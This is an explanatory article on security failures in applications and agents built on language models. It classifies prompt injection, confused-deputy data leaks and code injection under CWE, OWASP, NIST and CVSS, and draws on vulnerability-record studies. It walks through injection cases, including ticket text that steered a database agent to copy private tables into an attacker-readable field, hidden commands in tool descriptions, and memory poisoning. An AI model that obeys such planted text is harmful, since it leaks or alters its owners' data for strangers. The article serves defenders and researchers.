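# Integrity, authentication and authorization failures in applications built on language models

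## Security goals and the parts of a language-model application

A language-model application is a program that sends text to a large language model and uses the text it returns. The simplest ones display the answer on a screen. In others, called agents, the model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions that the application runs when the model calls them, such as a database query or a shell command. Agents raise the same security questions as any other networked software: who sent a request, whether the sender is authorized to make it, and whether anyone has tampered with the data or the instructions.

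Security engineers named these failures long before language models existed, and most of the names still apply. The main difference is that an outsider's ordinary prose, such as a complaint to customer support, can influence which commands an agent runs.

### Goals to preserve and checks that preserve them

A security goal is a property that a system should keep under attack. *An Introduction to Information Security* (Nieles, Dempsey and Pillitteri, 2017), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines information security through three goals. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those with permission to see it. Availability means that people can access and use information reliably and in time. Integrity means that nobody improperly modifies or destroys information.

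The primer distinguishes data integrity from system integrity. Data integrity holds when nobody has altered data without authorization, whether in storage, during processing or in transit. System integrity holds when a system performs its intended function free from unauthorized manipulation. Agents can lose either one. A forged balance in a customer's account is a loss of data integrity. An assistant that has started to work for someone other than its owner has lost system integrity, even if every stored record is still correct. In both cases, only those entitled to change data, instructions and code should do so. The definition that NIST takes from US law also covers authenticity, meaning that a message comes from its stated source. Treating authenticity separately makes it easier to see which check failed.

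NIST's glossary includes a fourth goal, accountability, which requires that each action be traceable to exactly one person or program. Accountability matters most after an incident, when someone has to reconstruct what happened, repair the damage and perhaps take legal action.

Authentication and authorization are checks. MITRE's *CWE Glossary*, which belongs to a public catalogue of software flaws called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), describes authentication as verifying that an actor has a specific identity, typically by asking for something that only that actor should be able to produce. Authorization is the decision whether an actor with a given identity may have access to a given resource. (NIST's primer also uses "authorization" for a senior official's decision to put a system into operation, which is a different matter.)

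Confidentiality, integrity and availability are states, and authentication and authorization are things a system does to maintain them. A failed check therefore tends to lead to the loss of one of those states. If a ticket system accepts edits without asking for a login, authentication has failed, and the altered tickets are a loss of integrity. If it asks for a login but then lets any customer open any ticket, authorization has failed, and the loss is of confidentiality. Authorization also depends on authentication, because a system that does not know who is calling cannot decide what the caller may do. It also cannot attribute the action later, which is why Nieles and colleagues treat authentication as the basis of both access control and accountability.

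Integrity can fail even when authentication and authorization both work. An employee with a valid login and permission to edit records may believe a caller's story and enter a false figure. NIST's primer gives the example of a user who leaves a terminal while still logged on, which lets someone else use the session. An agent is open to both problems because it connects to a database with valid credentials and then acts on whatever text arrives next.

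### Weakness, vulnerability, attack and consequence

Four more terms are often used interchangeably, and an ordinary web page can show how they differ. An online shop has a page where customers type an order number to see the order. A program pastes the typed text into a query in SQL, the language of most databases, and sends the query to the database server. The programmer expects digits, but if the program does not check for them properly, a customer can type something that the database will interpret as part of the command, which is called SQL injection.

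MITRE marks four points along the way:

- At the interaction point, the program reads the input.
- At the crossover point, it checks the input incorrectly, and from then on the text lacks a property that later code relies on.
- At the trigger point, it sends the finished query, and the software can no longer prevent itself from breaking its own security policy.
- At the activation point, the database server processes the query.

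The weakness is the general type of flaw, which many programs share. Here it is the failure to neutralize input before it becomes part of a query. The vulnerability is the exploitable instance of that flaw in this release of the shop's order page. MITRE's definition requires that exploiting a vulnerability harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, so the same unsafe query in a script that no outsider can reach is only a weakness. The attack is the act of sending the crafted text. The consequence is the resulting behavior that breaks the security policy, such as the database returning other people's orders.

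An attacker might use the same vulnerability in an order page to read addresses, change prices or delete the order table, each of which damages a different security goal. Readers can therefore infer little about the harm from the attack's name, and programmers need more than a description of the harm to know what to repair.

### A support assistant and its parts

Take a company that sells software subscriptions and receives support tickets through a public form. Its support staff use an assistant to triage them. When an employee asks the assistant to deal with the new tickets, it reads each one, looks up the customer's account, sets a priority, drafts a reply and keeps notes for next time.

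*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent into six components. The support assistant has five of them: a language model, a planning module that turns a goal into a sequence of actions, a memory, a layer that executes tools, and an orchestration framework around them. The orchestration framework is ordinary code that assembles the model's input, reads the output, runs the tools and repeats this until the task is done. The assistant lacks the sixth component, an interface to other agents, because it works alone.

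A framework often connects to its tools through a standard protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced MCP in 2024 so that applications could connect models to outside systems. Without tools, a model can only list steps, and the person has to open the calendar, find the document and send the email by hand (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). In the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, a host is the application that starts a connection, a client is the connector inside the host, and a server is the service that offers data or functions. Here the assistant is the host, and the ticket database is reached through a server.

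The protocol's design matters because the protocol is widely used. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of the development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. This is the company's own figure, and downloads are a poor measure of how many servers are running. The version of July 28, 2026, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) project calls a move to a stateless core, removes the session that used to link one request to the next. Each request now carries the information needed to process it, so any copy of a server can answer it. A server that used to rely on a check at the start of a session must now identify the caller on every request.

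Where such checks belong depends on the system's trust boundaries. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes a trust boundary as the line between areas of a system with different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a private network. Calls that cross this line often need authentication and authorization, and the system may need to validate or block data that crosses it.

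### One ticket, step by step

**Prompt assembly.** The ticket arrives through the public form, which should only let customers create tickets and read their own. When the employee starts the assistant, the framework assembles a prompt, a single body of text containing the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request, the ticket and perhaps some help articles. The application should authenticate the employee and restrict who can edit the standing instructions, which deserve the same protection as source code. No comparable check exists for the ticket. A login can establish which customer sent it, but not whether the assistant should follow any instructions it contains.

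**Model call.** The framework sends the prompt to the model, often on another company's servers, with a key that identifies the account. As with other web services, both sides authenticate, and encryption protects the text in transit. The reply is text, either a draft for the employee or a request to run a tool with certain arguments. The model provider delivers this text, but anyone whose words were in the prompt may have influenced it, so the application should trust it no more than the least reliable passage in the prompt.

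**Orchestration framework.** The model requests a tool, and the framework runs it. This is the first point in the sequence where ordinary code can block the call. The framework can check whether triage needs the tool, whether the arguments have the expected form, and whether a person should approve the action first. MCP supports such approval. The release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives the example of a server that pauses a call to request confirmation before deleting three files. Under the new rules, a server may send such requests only while it is processing a client's request, so each one traces back to something the user or the user's agent began.

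**Tool call.** The request now passes from the client to the server and on to the database. The framework supplies the call, and the model has chosen the arguments. The server should authenticate the caller and then check whether that caller may perform this action on this record. Under the new protocol, requests over HTTP carry the name of the operation in a header, where a gateway can read it without opening the message body. Servers reject any request whose header and body disagree, because otherwise a gateway could approve a harmless-looking operation while the server carried out a different one. In place of a session, a server can issue an identifier, such as one for a shopping basket, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument on later calls. Since text in the prompt can influence the arguments, a server should not treat possession of an identifier as proof of a right to use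 it.

Accountability also matters at this step. According to the Model Context Protocol project, a trace can now follow a tool call from the host through the client and the server to whatever the server calls next. The trace does not by itself show which sentence in the prompt led the model to make the call.

**Saved memory.** After the ticket, the assistant stores a note, for example that the customer has a special refund arrangement. The model writes the note, but its facts may come entirely from the customer. The checks are whether the assistant may write to that store, who can read the note later, and whether the note carries its provenance (verifiable evidence of where it came from and who has changed it). Chu explains that this step is hard to police because the harmful write looks like any other write, the later read looks like any other read, and no single session contains evidence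 of both.

**Stored credentials.** Every step above relies on keys, passwords or access tokens that the company has given the assistant. The company should keep them out of the prompt and limit who can read them. It should also limit what they permit, following the principle of least privilege, which the NIST primer defines as giving each entity the minimum resources and authorizations it needs for its function. An assistant that triages tickets needs to read tickets, set priorities and see a few account fields, but it doesn't need access to the payroll table.

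### Where a stranger's text meets the owner's

The customer's words and the company's instructions are first combined in the prompt, which makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, somebody places text in a model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction, against the wishes of the user or developer. As in the attack on the order page, data ends up acting as a command. In SQL, however, certain characters, which MITRE calls special elements, separate data from commands, and a program can neutralize them. A malicious sentence in a ticket does not need such characters, because it is in the same language as the instructions around it.

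Trusted and untrusted text first mix in the prompt, but they also mix elsewhere in the application. Tool results are added to the prompt, so text from an older ticket can enter it as a database result. Memory carries a stranger's words into later sessions. Tool descriptions from an outside MCP server appear alongside the developer's instructions, and Chu reports that a malicious server can hide commands in these descriptions. The model also sends tool arguments to a database or a shell, and a customer may have influenced the text in them.

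Chu ranks the principals in an agent system, which are the people, programs or agents that hold permissions or give instructions. The developer ranks highest, followed by the operator, the user and the environment, which includes everything that tools return. Chu argues that most agents implicitly trust text from the environment far more than its rank allows, and that every attack in the surveyed literature on tool execution stems from this misplaced trust. The claim about every attack is strong, and it depends on Chu's own classification of the survey's 116 papers, which no second reader checked. Misplaced trust does make attacks possible, which is easy to confirm in practice.

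In 2025 the security firm General Analysis demonstrated this attack on a system very close to the support assistant. The system used a database from Supabase, a hosting company, and the assistant was Cursor, a programming editor with a built-in agent. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes the three roles involved. The customer could only create a ticket and add messages to it. The human support agent could read and answer tickets but had no rights to sensitive tables. The developer's assistant connected with a special key that bypassed row-level security, the database rules that decide which rows each role can see. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) confirms that instructions in a data field directed the agent to fetch private data and write it back into a field that the attacker could read. This was a staged demonstration, and nobody reported a theft of real customer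 data.

No login failed in the demonstration, and the database accepted the key as designed. But the assistant used its own legitimate permissions on behalf of a party that lacked them, which engineers call the confused deputy problem. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, identifies three ingredients of the attack: access to private data, exposure to potentially malicious instructions, and a way to send data back out. A support assistant can hardly avoid exposure to malicious instructions, since its job is to read strangers' messages, and it can send data out by replying to customers. Its access to private data depends partly on configuration. If the assistant had used the human agent's limited role instead of the special key, the same ticket would still have exposed the model to the attacker's instruction, but the model could not have accessed the sensitive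 tables.

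## Classifying a vulnerability by attack, by weakness and by violated goal

The Supabase demonstration can be classified in at least three ways. The attack was a prompt injection, because text in a ticket took control of the assistant. The weakness was unnecessary privileges, because the assistant's key could read tables it did not need for handling tickets. The violated goal was confidentiality. Published catalogues differ in which of these classifications they use, and some mix them, so two security teams can report the same incident and seem to be describing different ones.

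A vulnerability in Langroid, a Python framework for building agents, is a good test case. The CVE program, which numbers publicly reported vulnerabilities, lists it as CVE-2025-46725. One of Langroid's agents answers questions about a collection of documents. The model writes a plan for finding the answer, and the plan can include a calculation over a table of data. The framework passed that calculation to pandas, a Python library for data analysis, which evaluated it as code. An attacker who could influence the model's output could therefore run commands on the machine hosting the agent.

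### CWE and the flaw in the code

The Common Weakness Enumeration sorts vulnerabilities by the flaw a programmer would have to repair. Its entries form a tree, from very abstract "pillars" through classes and bases down to variants, which usually concern one language or technology. Langroid's flaw belongs under CWE-94, code injection, in which a program builds code from outside input and fails to neutralize the parts that could change what the code does. CWE-95, a variant of CWE-94, is a closer match because it covers input that goes into a function that evaluates text as code.

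Two newer CWE entries cover a model's input and output. CWE-1427 applies when an application builds prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing the user's text from the developer's instructions. CWE-1426 applies when an application calls a generative model whose behavior it cannot directly control and does not properly check that the output complies with its security, content or privacy policy.

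An attack on Langroid can involve all three kinds of flaw, since the attacker's words enter a prompt, nobody checks the model's answer, and the framework runs it. MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, the full entry for CWE-1427, treats such a sequence as a chain. In one of its examples, a library uses a model to write database queries and chart the results. Prompt injection (CWE-1427) let an attacker run arbitrary Python code (CWE-94) in place of the charting code.

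The choice of entry matters because it suggests a repair. CWE-94 points the programmer to the evaluation call, and CWE-1427 to the prompt, where people dispute how much can be repaired. MITRE rates sanitizing user input as highly effective. In its example, a program takes two CWE numbers and asks a chatbot to explain the difference between them. An attacker adds an unrelated request after the second number, and the fix is to accept only text in the exact format of a CWE number. This works because valid input has a fixed format, unlike the text of a support ticket.

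ReversingLabs, a software security company, collected less hopeful opinions. Jason Soroko of the security firm Sectigo said that prompts have no equivalent of SQL's parameterized queries, which keep values separate from commands, so every mitigation lowers the probability of an attack without bringing it to zero. Steve Wilson, who founded the best-known list of language-model risks, said that prompt injection once seemed comparable to SQL injection, a flaw developers could largely avoid with enough care, but that the comparison had proved false. If they are right, CWE-1427 fits awkwardly in the catalogue, because a programmer can reduce the flaw but cannot remove it.

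The boundary of CWE-1427 is also unclear. MITRE calls "prompt injection" an attack-oriented term for modifying prompts, whether through this weakness or another. In its description of CWE-1427, MITRE warns about untrusted external sources that an application adds to its prompts. But it advises people who assign CWE numbers that another weakness may be the root cause when the text came from a third party that the application should not have trusted. Someone classifying the Supabase ticket could reasonably choose CWE-1427 or another weakness.

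MITRE, which maintains the catalogue, acknowledges in *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* that it is still difficult to distinguish common attacks on AI from the weaknesses underneath them. This selection of entries, numbered 1448 and published in April 2026, contains 17 of the catalogue's 944 weaknesses. Only four are specific to AI: CWE-1426, CWE-1427, unsafe settings for a generative model, and the failure to handle inputs altered to fool a recognition system. The other 13 are long-known weaknesses such as path traversal, cross-site scripting and command injection. MITRE explains that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from weaknesses found in most kinds of software.

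The repairs for those 13 are well known, which helps developers. As a checklist, though, the selection is incomplete because it includes missing authorization (CWE-862) but not missing authentication (CWE-306). Missing authentication caused a vulnerability in PraisonAI, an agent framework with a server that accepted requests without a login. A team that reviewed its agent against these 17 entries alone could overlook the same flaw.

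CWE records violated goals, but only in a secondary field. For CWE-1427, that field lists confidentiality, integrity, availability and access control. MITRE explains that the consequences depend entirely on what the model is connected to. The result may be an offensive sentence in one application and remote code execution in another. Since the field includes every goal, it cannot help anyone decide which one is at risk in a particular product.

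### NIST and the attacker's objective

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by NIST, classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Its index of attacks is arranged mainly by goal. For generative AI, the headings are availability violations, integrity violations, privacy compromises, misuse violations and supply-chain attacks.

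Indirect prompt injection, in which the malicious text comes from material the model reads rather than from the user, has one identifier but appears in the index three times, under availability, integrity and privacy. The term "prompt injection" on its own appears under those three and also under misuse. The repetition makes sense because the same technique can stop a service, corrupt its answers or steal information from it.

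The same arrangement makes it hard to classify a vulnerability that nobody has exploited yet, because the scheme classifies attacks and one vulnerability can permit several. An attacker who uses the Langroid flaw to run code might delete, alter or copy files, and each of these attacks falls under a different heading.

Supply chain is an odd heading in an index of objectives, since it describes how the attacker gets in. The index also has no heading for failed authentication or failed authorization. This is consistent, because both are checks rather than states to preserve, but it leaves readers unable to look up a failure to check who is calling. The PraisonAI flaw, a server without a login, probably falls outside the taxonomy, because Vassilev and colleagues define their field as the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. The taxonomy is most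 useful to someone who has data or a service to protect and wants to know which attacks threaten it.

An earlier scheme based on goals came from researchers who studied applications built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In their setting, a user sends a question to an application, which adds specialist knowledge and forwards the question to the model, and the answer returns by the same route. The threat is either a malicious application developer or an outsider who can tamper with the application's database. The researchers showed that both could get around OpenAI's restrictions and moderation, so that users received biased, toxic or false answers, or answers that endangered their privacy. They proposed four properties that a safe application should have:

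- integrity
- source identification
- attack detectability
- utility preservation

Integrity carries over directly from ordinary security, and source identification is close to authenticity. Attack detectability has no counterpart among the traditional goals, although it serves some of the same purposes as accountability. Utility preservation is a condition on the defense, which should keep the application useful for honest questions. Omitting authorization was reasonable for applications that only answered questions, but it makes these goals a poor fit for an agent that can delete a table.

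### OWASP's lists of risks

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit organization known for its "top ten" lists of security risks. Its GenAI Security Project maintains one list for applications built on language models and another for agents. Both lists are meant to alert developers to risks, and neither classifies those risks by a single principle.

Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells testing tools, lists the 2026 entries in their official order and matches them to the previous edition. The last column below is an interpretation of each entry's name and is not part of OWASP's text.

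| 2026 rank | Entry | 2025 rank | What the name describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | An attack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | A consequence |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | A cause in the application's design |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A route into the application |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | An attack |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | A missing limit |
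| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | A consequence |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as system prompt leakage | A consequence |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in one component |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | A weakness |

The entries overlap, and the Supabase demonstration fits all of the top three. Respan attributes excessive agency to too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. An example is an email extension that only needs to read messages but can also send them.

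People disagree about how much agency is "excessive." Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own failures, so restricting it for safety could make it less secure. His objection concerns general freedom of action and applies less to restricting a specific permission, such as a triage assistant's access to payroll records.

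OWASP carefully distinguishes improper output handling, in which an application uses a model's output unsafely, from misinformation, in which the output is wrong. When Langroid evaluates a model's calculation, that is improper output handling even if the arithmetic is correct. Categories can also disappear while the flaws they covered remain. The 2023 edition had an entry for insecure plugin design, plugins being an early form of tool. That entry's subject is now split between excessive agency, which covers what a tool may do, and supply chain, which covers where the tool came from.

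OWASP published the agentic list in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce its ten categories:

- ASI01, agent goal hijack
- ASI02, tool misuse
- ASI03, identity and privilege abuse
- ASI04, agentic supply-chain vulnerabilities
- ASI05, unexpected code execution
- ASI06, memory and context poisoning
- ASI07, insecure communication between agents
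- ASI08, cascading failures
- ASI09, exploitation of people's trust in agents
- ASI10, rogue agents

This list also mixes different kinds of category. Memory poisoning is an attack, cascading failure is a way damage spreads, and a rogue agent may involve no attacker at all. But the list is useful here because it gives identity and privilege their own category, which can include credential problems whether or not anyone injected a prompt.

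OWASP's language-model list covers a model that is a component of an application, and its agentic list covers a model that acts, using tools and memory and affecting other systems. The support assistant fits both descriptions. According to Respan, OWASP advises reading the two lists together.

### How votes and incidents produced the 2026 order

Earlier editions of the language-model list relied only on practitioners' judgment. For the 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) tested that judgment against incident records. The project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built classifiers to sort them, and 6,639 records (86%) had enough detail to be sorted.

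The vote received three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one-quarter. The project leaders told ReversingLabs that the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of data should not outweigh practitioners' collective judgment. The incident data can therefore change an entry's position when they differ widely from the vote, but they cannot determine the list as a whole.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and the vote and the incident record agreed closely. Unbounded consumption, which covers runaway computing costs as well as attacks on availability, rose furthest, from tenth to sixth. Improper output handling fell furthest, from fifth to tenth, although its scope grew. Advait Patel, who created an OWASP security tool, attributed the fall to other risks being more urgent, not to applications handling output better.

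Prompt injection stayed first in the OWASP LLM Top 10, but on incident counts alone it would not have made the list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams fight it hard, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. Misinformation, by contrast, moved up from ninth to seventh. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), it ranked low in the vote but high in the incident data, the largest gap of any entry.

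The explanation for the low count of prompt injection incidents is plausible, but the count does not prove it. The count would also be low if successful attacks were rare for some other reason, or if companies kept them quiet. Vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in products that other people install, so a company that loses data through its own misconfigured assistant may have nothing to submit. Classification could also lower the count. An attacker could exploit Langroid through an injected prompt, but the vulnerability's record describes code injection. If OWASP's classifiers gave each incident one label based on the recorded flaw, they would not count this attack as prompt injection.

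The ranking is therefore best read as informed advice about where to look first. Patel pointed out that the vote measures what practitioners worry about and the incident data measures what has caused harm. A team cannot tell from either which risk is greatest in its own application.

### Amazon Q and the GitHub exploit

OWASP's announcement of the agentic list illustrates several categories with well-known incidents, and two of the choices are debatable. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite the Amazon Q incident, in which an outsider slipped a destructive instruction into a coding assistant before release, as an example of tool misuse. They cite the GitHub MCP exploit, in which text in a public project led an agent to disclose data from private ones, as an example of a supply-chain vulnerability.

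Classified by violated goal, Amazon Q is primarily a loss of integrity, because someone with no right to change the product's instructions changed them. The altered instruction reached customers through the supply chain, inside official software. Tool misuse describes what the agent would have done next. The GitHub case is a loss of confidentiality. Authorization failed because the agent used its owner's access to private projects for a stranger who had none. Nobody needed to tamper with the server, so by the usual meaning of "supply chain," the two cases' labels look almost reversed.

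OWASP's choices have some merit. An agent loads some of its components while it runs, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues count the poisoning of those components as a supply-chain problem. On that view, text fetched through a connected server is also a component. Labeling the Amazon Q case "tool misuse" draws attention to a useful defense, which is to limit what an assistant can delete even when its instructions are corrupt. But a developer who checked the origin of the GitHub server because of the "supply chain" label would find nothing wrong with it.

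These examples take up only a few words in an announcement, so they are poor evidence of how OWASP would fully classify the cases. OWASP's incident tracker, *ASI Agentic Exploits & Incidents*, allows several labels per incident. The announcement lists EchoLeak, an attack in which an email caused Microsoft's Copilot to leak confidential data, only under goal hijack, while the tracker also labels it as tool misuse and as memory and context poisoning. Several labels describe the incident better but make it harder to count how often each kind of failure occurs.

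### CVSS and the size of the harm

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) does not name a type of flaw. It gives each vulnerability a score from 0 to 10, which organizations use to decide what to patch first. Under version 3.1, an assessor rates the damage to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) as none, low or high, which correspond to 0, 0.22 and 0.56. The impact sub-score (ISS) combines them:

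ISS = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

Each bracket represents what remains of one goal after the attack. Multiplying the brackets gives what remains overall, and subtracting the product from 1 gives the overall loss. The three losses therefore don't simply add up, and ISS reaches only 0.915 even when all three are high.

The PraisonAI flaw has a score of 7.3. Low ratings for all three goals produce that figure:

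ISS = 1 − (0.78 × 0.78 × 0.78) = 0.525

When the damage stays within the part of the system that the vulnerable software controls, CVSS multiplies ISS by 6.42, which gives an impact of 3.37. A second calculation measures how easy the attack is. For an uncomplicated attack over a network, with no login and no help from a user, it is

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The sum is 7.26, which CVSS rounds up to 7.3. For a flaw that an attacker can reach over a network without a login or a user's help, no other combination of ratings gives 7.3. If those conditions hold, the full set of ratings, called a vector, follows from the score:

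AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:L/I:L/A:L

The vector has no entry for failed authentication. The closest is PR:N, which means the attacker needs no privileges beforehand. PR:N would also apply to SQL injection on an online shop's public order page, which is not meant to require a login. PraisonAI's server should have required one, but the vector does not record that difference.

The score alone is even less specific, because the formula treats the three goals identically. Replacing a loss of confidentiality with an equal loss of integrity leaves the score unchanged. A vulnerability as easy to exploit as PraisonAI's that causes a high loss of confidentiality and no other damage scores 7.5, barely more than PraisonAI's 7.3 for a low loss of all three.

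A CVSS base score also cannot reflect what each customer has connected to an agent. An exposed server that can start a workflow to summarize news is a minor problem, but one that can start a workflow to issue refunds could be expensive. CVSS is useful because it lets an organization with hundreds of unpatched vulnerabilities compare them on one scale, provided that someone then considers what the affected agent can do.

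### The Langroid vulnerability under each scheme

In the table below, CWE-94 is the catalogue's number for code injection. The other labels come from applying each scheme's definitions to the flaw and are not official filings.

| Scheme | Label for CVE-2025-46725 | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE | CWE-94, code injection, or its variant CWE-95 | The operation to repair | That a model wrote the code |
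| OWASP, language-model list | LLM10:2026, improper output handling, with LLM01:2026, prompt injection, as a way in | That the application relied on unchecked output | How much damage could follow |
| OWASP, agentic list | ASI05, unexpected code execution | That an agent can end up running an attacker's code | Whether the prompt, the evaluation call or the permissions need repair |
| NIST taxonomy | Prompt injection, under availability, integrity or privacy | What an attacker might want | The faulty operation |
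| Four properties from the GPT-4 period | Integrity | That the answer no longer follows faithfully from the question | That the attacker can control the host |
| CVSS v3.1 | A score, with an ISS of 0.915 if all three losses are high | How severe the flaw is compared with others | The type of flaw and the part played by the model |

The CWE label is most useful to a Langroid developer, because replacing or restricting the evaluation call would fix the vulnerability regardless of how the attacker's text reached the model. A company that uses Langroid cannot wait for every such fix, so it gains more from OWASP's categories, which encourage it to check what else the agent can run and with whose permissions. After a break-in, investigators need the violated goals, since these determine whether to look for stolen, altered or missing data. CVSS helps whoever has to decide how soon to install the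 patch.

None of these labels directly shows whether authentication or authorization failed. CWE comes closest, with separate entries for missing authentication and missing authorization, but an assessor who has already chosen CWE-94 may not add another. The omission matters for agents because code injection is a smaller problem in a process that can read one folder than in one that has credentials for a customer database. An incident report should therefore name the failed or missing check alongside the weakness and the violated goal.

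OWASP has tried to connect the schemes. Invicti reports that an appendix to the 2026 list maps its ten entries to nine other frameworks, including CWE. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. Such tables help people find related guidance, but the labels they link are not exact equivalents. In CWE, "excessive agency" is an alternative name for CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges. OWASP's entry of the same name also covers unnecessary functions and actions that run without human approval, so an agent with only the permissions it needs could still fall under it. OWASP's identifiers also need to be cited with a year, because LLM06 meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition and means unbounded consumption in the 2026 edition.

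## What the vulnerability records show

The Langroid and PraisonAI vulnerabilities are two of many thousands in public databases of software flaws. A typical entry names the affected package and versions and gives a severity rating and a CWE number. Several research teams have sorted and counted the entries that concern language-model software. Their counts help show whether this software has new kinds of flaw and how often an attack depends on the model.

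### Mostly old weaknesses

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched GitHub's advisory database for entries from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention language models, their vendors, agent frameworks, MCP or vector databases. They found 295 advisories affecting 133 packages. The advisories carry 99 different CWE numbers, and these ten occur most often:

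| CWE | Weakness | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-94 | Code injection | 24 |
| CWE-77 | Command injection | 22 |
| CWE-502 | Deserialization of untrusted data | 22 |
| CWE-78 | Operating-system command injection | 19 |
| CWE-79 | Cross-site scripting | 19 |
| CWE-22 | Path traversal | 18 |
| CWE-1333 | Inefficient regular expressions | 14 |
| CWE-770 | Allocating resources without limits | 12 |
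| CWE-400 | Uncontrolled resource consumption | 11 |
| CWE-89 | SQL injection | 11 |

Half of the ten weaknesses are forms of injection. Deserialization means rebuilding a program's objects from a file or message, which can run code that an attacker has hidden there. In path traversal, a crafted file name makes a program access files outside the folder it should stay in. The three resource weaknesses let an attacker slow down or stop a service.

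Web developers have dealt with all of these weaknesses for years, and Shifat and colleagues conclude that language-model software shows no new class of weakness in its code. That is plausible, but their method would have had trouble detecting one. They took the CWE numbers from the advisories, and people who file advisories choose from the existing catalogue, so they would probably put a new kind of flaw under the closest existing number.

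CWE-1426, the newer entry for unchecked model output, is missing from the table above, but an earlier study, *SoK* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), assigned it to 28 of 529 vulnerabilities (about 5%) found in 75 projects from January 2023 to October 2024. In the study's examples, prompt injection leads to a malicious database query, Python code that runs on a server, or a script in a web page. These final operations are old, and only the source of the bad input is new. Someone who classifies by the faulty operation will therefore agree with Shifat's team, but someone who classifies by the unchecked input can reasonably call CWE-1426 a new weakness.

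### Model involvement and overlapping risks

GitHub's advisories have no field that shows whether a language model is involved, so Shifat and colleagues read the documentation of all 133 packages. They judged that 84 packages exist mainly to run or coordinate language models, and these account for 226 advisories. Another 16 are general tools that often support such systems, with 34 advisories. The remaining 33 packages, with 35 advisories, matched a search term but have little to do with language models. The table of CWE numbers includes those 35 advisories, which are about an eighth of the advisories it is based on.

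The team then drew 100 advisories at random from the two relevant groups, and two annotators labeled them with OWASP's 2025 list of language-model risks. An advisory could have several labels:

- Supply chain: 44 advisories
- Excessive agency: 20
- Prompt injection: 18
- Sensitive information disclosure: 17
- Unbounded consumption: 17
- Improper output handling: 12
- Data and model poisoning: 7
- Vector and embedding weaknesses: 1

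No advisory in the sample concerned system prompt leakage or misinformation.

The annotators applied the supply-chain label to ordinary flaws in a package, plugin or framework that other applications depend on, as well as to tampering, so the figure of 44 is not a count of packages that attackers had tampered with. Nine of the 44 were operating-system command injections, and six were services without authentication. Almost any flaw in a shared package is a supply-chain risk to the people who install it, so a database of package flaws will produce many such labels.

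Thirty-seven of the 100 advisories have more than one label, and seven combine prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency. In these seven, an attacker's text influences the arguments that a model gives to a tool, the application does not check them, and the tool can run them as a command. The CWE number describes only the last step, usually as command injection.

Prompt injection ranked third in this sample, far higher than in OWASP's incident counts. Part of that gap could come from differences in the records, and part probably comes from allowing several labels per advisory.

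### Vulnerabilities that need a model

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the model matters to the attack. It defines an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability as one that an attacker can exploit only if a language model takes part. An LLM-ecosystem vulnerability is also in language-model software, but the attack works without any action by the model.

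Langroid's flaw is in the loop, because the model has to write the malicious calculation before the framework evaluates it. Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library for running models, had a vulnerability with a similar result but a different cause: a crafted model file could run an attacker's code as soon as a program loaded it, before the model produced any output. This is an LLM-ecosystem vulnerability because the attack doesn't depend on the model's output, and PraisonAI's missing login is one for the same reason.

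A model can contribute to a vulnerability in three ways. It can write something that another program executes, such as code or a database query. It can make a decision, such as which tool to use and with what arguments. Or it can produce output that the application displays or parses unsafely.

To find out how common such vulnerabilities are, the team started with 230 open-source components listed on huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software. They searched three vulnerability databases for these components and had 2,888 records after removing duplicates. Five security researchers then traced how each attack would proceed, labeled the records independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. They judged 2,772 of the vulnerabilities unrelated to language models. The other 116 form a dataset called LiLCVE, which contains 75 LLM-ecosystem and 41 LLM-in-the-loop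 vulnerabilities.

The 41 fall into five categories:

| What happens to the model's output | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| The application runs it as code or evaluates it as an expression | 20 |
| The application runs it as a database query | 7 |
| It selects a tool or supplies a tool's arguments | 7 |
| The application displays it unsafely, for example as a web page | 4 |
| A parser or dispatcher processes it unsafely | 3 |

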